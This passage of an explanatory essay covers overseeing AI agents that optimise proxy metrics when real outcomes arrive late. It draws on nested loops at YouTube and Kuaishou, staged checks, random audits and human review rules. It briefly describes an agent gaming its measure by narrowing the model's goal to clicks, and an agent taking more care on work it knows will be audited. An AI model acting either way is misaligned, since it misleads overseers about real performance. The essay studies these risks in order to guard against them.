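These results suggest three reasons to stop searching. The first is that more attempts may add too little to justify running them, since doubling from 100 to 200 adds only 0.12 standard deviations at r = 0.5. The second is that the score has risen above any that people have compared with true outcomes, so nobody knows whether the proxy still works there. The third is that audits show higher scores no longer go with better work. All three reasons follow from the mathematics, but a team would have to experiment to find where to set the limits for its own agent.

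### A fast loop inside a slow one

A company that learned only whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses this example to explain why many systems have two loops. A fast inner loop learns from plentiful but possibly misleading measures, such as a company's daily user count. A slow outer loop uses the true outcome, such as bankruptcy, to remove whatever the inner loop got wrong.

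The outer loop is more useful if it also corrects the proxy. Branwen describes how DeepMind trained agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Within each game, agents learned from points for events such as picking up a flag, which happened often but didn't guarantee a win. A slower process compared 30 agents by matches won and replaced weak ones with copies of strong ones, altering the copies' rewards along with other settings. The process therefore replaced bad rewards with ones that led to more wins.

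Bankruptcy is much less effective at improving real companies because a successful company can't copy itself reliably. Software agents can be copied reliably, but a business with one product still can't go through 30 bankruptcies to find out which agent should run it.

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nested loops at YouTube. In the fast loop, an agent proposes changes to the model that recommends videos, trains the changed models, and scores them on existing data. In the slow loop, another agent ranks the candidates once a day, gives the best ones live traffic, and collects results that take days or weeks to arrive. Both agents read a shared journal of every past attempt, so the fast-loop agent can abandon ideas that score well on existing data but fail with real users.

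If an agent can change how a team measures success, the team needs a separate measure to judge the agent's work. For example, an agent could reduce a model's prediction error by having it predict only clicks, which is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction. So when an agent changed the model's goal, Wang and colleagues scored the result in other ways, such as by how well the model's ratings matched which videos people watched for a long time.

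Wang and colleagues report nine changes that raised the main metric for that part of YouTube by between 0.06% and 1.10%, with eight of the gains statistically significant. Six of the nine also significantly improved a metric for YouTube as a whole. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of recent manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric. But the results cover successful launches and don't show how many live tests failed. They also didn't compare the system with one that had only the fast loop. Removing the journal made the agent much worse at reducing error on existing data, but that experiment doesn't measure what the live results contributed.

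*AgentX* (2026) shows more clearly how often the fast loop is wrong. It describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. In one study, agents combined ideas from research papers into new recommendation models, and 104 of these beat a simplified version of the company's model on public data. The company tested 22 of them on real users. Five improved the live metrics, and two were good enough to launch.

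### A worked example with five checks

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a subscription app in one quarter, and 50 of them would raise the share of customers who stay for 90 days. Each change must pass five checks, with the assumed figures below.

| Check | Changes entering (good ones) | Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Cost per change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1,000 (50) | 80% | 40% | $1 | 5 minutes |
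| Model judge | 420 (40) | 80% | 25% | $2 | 5 minutes |
| Human reviewer | 127 (32) | 75% | 40% | $50 | 2 days |
| Small release | 62 (24) | 75% | 50% | $300 | 14 days |
| 90-day retention test | 37 (18) | 80% | 2.5% | $1,000 | 90 days |

The last check is the bottleneck because each test needs many customers. If 80% of customers normally stay, detecting a rise to 82% takes about 6,000 customers in each group, so a company with 60,000 available customers can run five two-group tests at a time. If it picks five of the 37 remaining changes at random, an average of two to three will be good, and the tests will confirm about two.

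Even if the agent proposed 2,000 changes or the reviewer worked twice as fast, there would still be only two confirmed improvements. The agent could fill the five places with 135 proposals, at a total cost of about $8,600 instead of $31,800.

The company would do better to improve its use of the retention test. It could compare nine changes with one shared control group, which would confirm about 3.5 improvements per quarter. But if the control group happened to do badly, several useless changes would look good at once. The company could also use its surplus of candidates to make the earlier checks stricter. If four of the five changes tested were then good, it would confirm 3.2 improvements. If behaviour after 30 days predicted 90-day retention well, as a surrogate index might show, the company could run three times as many tests.

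The Kuaishou system ran into a similar bottleneck. In three weeks, its agents produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed a first review, 100 reached live tests, and ten qualified for launch. Of the 268 ideas rejected at the first review, 64.7% failed because they needed an unavailable setting, such as one already in use by another experiment. The team concluded that checking for such conflicts before generating ideas would help more than using a smarter agent.

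Kuaishou could also make up for weaker ideas by running more experiments. Only 2.7% of the agents' ideas qualified for launch, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas, but each agent worker ran about 12 experiments at a time, while each engineer ran 1.5. A company with room for only five tests can't compensate this way, so halving its share of good ideas would roughly halve its confirmed improvements. If 2.5% of useless changes pass a live test, as in the worked example, about two of Kuaishou's ten successes are false positives.

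Choosing what to test next matters more when trials are scarce. *RecHarness* (2026) argues that a language model free to choose its own direction wastes costly and noisy trials, and proposes basing the choice on both prior knowledge and the results so far.

### What delay costs a learner

While one test runs, the agent has to make other decisions without its result. Researchers usually measure the resulting loss as regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best single choice in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where results vary randomly around fixed averages, but multiplies it in adversarial problems, where conditions can change in whatever way is worst for the learner.

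Suppose the agent makes T decisions and each result arrives τ decisions late. Ignoring constant factors, *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the regret as

√T + τ in the stochastic case, and √(τT) in the adversarial case.

With 10,000 decisions and no delay, regret would be about 100. If each result arrives 100 decisions late, regret rises to 200 in the stochastic case and 1,000 in the adversarial case.

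The larger number makes sense if the system runs 100 copies of a learner and gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. Each copy makes 100 decisions and has a regret of about √100 = 10, for a total of about 1,000. The copies don't share what they learn, so each has to learn everything for itself. In a stable environment, the system can pool the results, and delay mainly hurts early on, before any results arrive.

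A pricing agent probably faces something in between, because customers' tastes change slowly but competitors may respond to its prices. Making decisions faster doesn't remove the problem of delayed results, because the agent then makes more decisions before the results arrive. Over three years, a 90-day delay affects about 8% of decisions, whether the agent makes one a day or a hundred.

A learner can use a decision to update its estimates before the result arrives. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (2026) analyses learners that act on a guess about the missing feedback and correct for any error later. For example, an agent might assume that a change raised retention by three points, find out after 90 days that it raised it by one, and take two points off its estimate. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) studies an algorithm that updates on intermediate outcomes as they arrive, such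 as whether a customer is still active after a week, and compares it with a copy that waits for the final result. These methods need reasonable guesses, or past data that show how early outcomes relate to late ones.

This theory mostly concerns algorithms that choose from a fixed set of options, so it is only a rough guide for a language model that invents new ones. A practical precaution is to keep pending changes independent of each other. In the worked example, 18 of the 37 changes that reach the retention test are good. If the agent built each change on the one before without waiting for results, the chance that the first four were all good would be only about 6%.

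### Crediting a late result to the right decision

By the time a 90-day result arrives, the agent may have changed the product dozens of times. To learn from the result, it needs a record made at the time of the decision. The record should state what changed and for which customers, the expected effect and its uncertainty, what people should observe along the way, and when someone will check. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work persistence" for how far an agent's responsibility stays open after it delivers something. An agent with persistent work has to track which of its responsibilities are still open.

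*AgentX* describes how such a record prevented a wrong conclusion. An agent added a component called a gate to a recommendation model and, before training, listed what should be visible if the gate worked. The model's ranking score rose by 0.0003, but the logs showed that the gate's output had stayed near zero throughout training. The gate couldn't have caused the gain, so the system didn't record a success. The agent then fixed the gate by changing one line. The score rose by 0.0022, and every step the agent had predicted appeared in the logs.

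The system also requires at least two independent runs before it uses a lesson in later work, and another agent first tries to disprove the proposed explanation. These rules seem sensible, but they are a single example, and nobody has shown how much they improve later ideas. Measuring that would require running the same system with and without them.

If two changes always reached the same customers, a company can't separate their effects using its records. It can avoid this problem by randomising each change independently, so that some customers get both, some get one, and some get neither. Each customer can then also take part in several tests, which would relieve the bottleneck in the worked example as long as the changes don't interfere with each other.

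An agent that rewrites its own instructions has a similar problem, because a good final result may come from an attempt made under the old instructions. Lin and colleagues therefore let the system submit any of its attempts, but it keeps new instructions only if an attempt made with them wins. That attempt must win regardless of the order in which the model judge sees the candidates, because judges can favour a position.

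Their system rejected 89.3% of the updates that had made the work worse, compared with 71.2% for the next best method overall. But about 22% of the updates it kept that made a measurable difference were harmful. The full system solved 37.0% of the office tasks. A comparison system with access to the benchmark's real scores solved 42.6%, although it also used a different search method. Better internal checks therefore helped but didn't fully replace outside feedback. Lin and colleagues note that their method may miss delayed effects and that it needs attempts it can isolate and repeat, which rules out many irreversible actions.

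### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Some hard-to-verify tasks contain parts that are easy to verify. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes contract-first decomposition, a method it credits to an earlier work, *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Before work starts, whoever delegates the task asks how they will know that it is done. If the result would be too subjective or complex to check reliably, they keep splitting the task until an automated test, a formal proof or another suitable method can check each part.

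The pricing change could be split into calculating each customer's bill, which a program can check exactly, and explaining the new price in an email, which a person can read in a minute. This leaves the reviewer with less to judge and makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

But each part can pass its tests while the whole fails. Suppose one agent adds a half-price offer to a $20 plan and another adds a $10 credit for referring a friend. Both features pass their own tests, but a customer who uses both pays nothing. Early versions of the Qwen team's evaluator missed this kind of failure. Small risks also add up across parts. If each of 20 parts passes its check but still has a 2% chance of a hidden fault, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is faulty.

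Splitting a task therefore doesn't remove the need to test the whole, for example by buying a subscription with every combination of offers. It also can't make it easier to answer the central question of the pricing change, which is whether the new price will drive customers away. Customers may leave even if the bill is correct and the email is clear.

Li and colleagues argue for contract-first decomposition as part of a proposed framework for evaluating agent platforms, but they haven't tested the framework yet. A simple experiment could test the decomposition by giving agents the same tasks whole and split into checked parts, then comparing how often the finished work succeeds and how much time people spend on it.

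### Random audits of the proxy

A proxy can become less accurate as an agent changes, so the company has to keep auditing a sample of the agent's work with a better measure and comparing the results with the proxy's scores. It should choose the sample at random and not let the agent know which work it will audit, since the agent could take more care with those cases. Combining the audit results with the proxy's scores for the rest of the work, as in prediction-powered inference, can make the estimate of the agent's performance more precise.

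Accepted work is easier to audit than rejected work. In the worked example, about 75% of the changes the model judge accepts are bad, so even 20 reviews would show that it accepts too many bad changes. The judge rejects 293 changes, of which eight are good, and a random sample of 20 would contain none of the eight more than half the time. It would take about 73 reviews to have a 90% chance of including at least one. A small audit of rejected work can therefore show only that the judge isn't rejecting a large share of good changes.

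Comparing the proxy with true outcomes takes much longer. Five retention tests a quarter produce 20 outcomes in a year. If the true correlation were 0.5, an estimate from 20 outcomes would have a standard error of about 0.17, so the company could easily mistake a mediocre proxy for a poor one. Testing only the highest-scoring changes makes the estimate worse, because their scores are too similar to show whether higher scores mean better results. The company can get an earlier warning by comparing each check with the next one, for example by having people review a sample of the model judge's decisions.

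The results from YouTube and Kuaishou don't replace such audits, because they cover only the changes that the systems selected for testing on users, so they don't show how many good ideas the systems discarded earlier.

### Limiting what the agent can do alone

Proxies are most dangerous when an agent can use them to justify an irreversible action. The Elastic Loop's *Loops*, a practitioner's guide, recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change code, merge it, deploy it or contact users. It lists seven things to consider before letting an agent work longer without a check, including how easily people could reverse a mistake and how good the available evidence will be. The guide offers no measurements, but it usefully distinguishes instructions, which provide context, from permissions, which limit what the agent can do.

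The video platforms YouTube and Kuaishou restrict their agents in different ways. The prompt for YouTube's ranking agent includes an instruction to keep certain metrics within set limits, which the model could misread or ignore, and people review the results of live tests. Kuaishou's system also has a list of settings that agents may change, and it blocks changes to any others. It applies new settings to a small share of traffic first and stops the release if monitoring detects instability.

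A small release limits the damage from a mistake. If a bad change costs $10 per customer, releasing it to 600 customers instead of 60,000 reduces the loss from $600,000 to $6,000. But many small actions, such as a hundred unwanted emails a day, can also add up to a lot of damage, so an agent needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. A small release also won't reveal harm that appears slowly, such as the damage from Amazon's pop-up advertisements.

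### When a person should decide

Asking a person about everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and it would also exhaust the reviewers. As a rough rule, a review is worth its cost if

(chance that the agent is wrong) × (chance that the reviewer notices) × (cost of the mistake) > cost of the review

If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer notices 60% of its mistakes, and a review costs $50, then a review is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $4,200. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide to its error rate, because an agent that has misunderstood the goal may be very confident. Random audits of the same kind of decision give a better estimate.

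The rule works badly for decisions unlike any the agent has made, since nobody knows how often it gets them wrong. It makes sense to send those to a person automatically, along with irreversible actions, results with unusually high proxy scores, and cases where the goal is unclear.

In Kuaishou's live tests, a severe decline in an important metric blocks the change, a moderate decline sends it to a person for review, and some metrics are only monitored. A change with a large benefit can go ahead despite a moderate decline if reviewers approve an exception. This avoids discarding good changes because of noise, but it also puts pressure on reviewers to accept any change with a big enough gain. The bug that raised Bing's revenue by over 30% would have looked like a strong candidate, so reviewers need to ask why a metric rose as well as how much.

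Kuaishou doesn't report how often people overruled the agents or whether they were right to do so. To find out, the company could run a random sample of borderline changes as small, reversible tests regardless of what the reviewers decided, then compare those decisions with the results.

Someone also has to be responsible for checking results that arrive after everyone has moved on. The Elastic Loop advises teams to decide in advance who will collect the evidence, when they will examine it, and what would make them reopen the work. For the pricing change, the team could name someone to compare the two groups of customers after 90 days and again after a year, and agree now on how many lost customers would justify restoring the old price.
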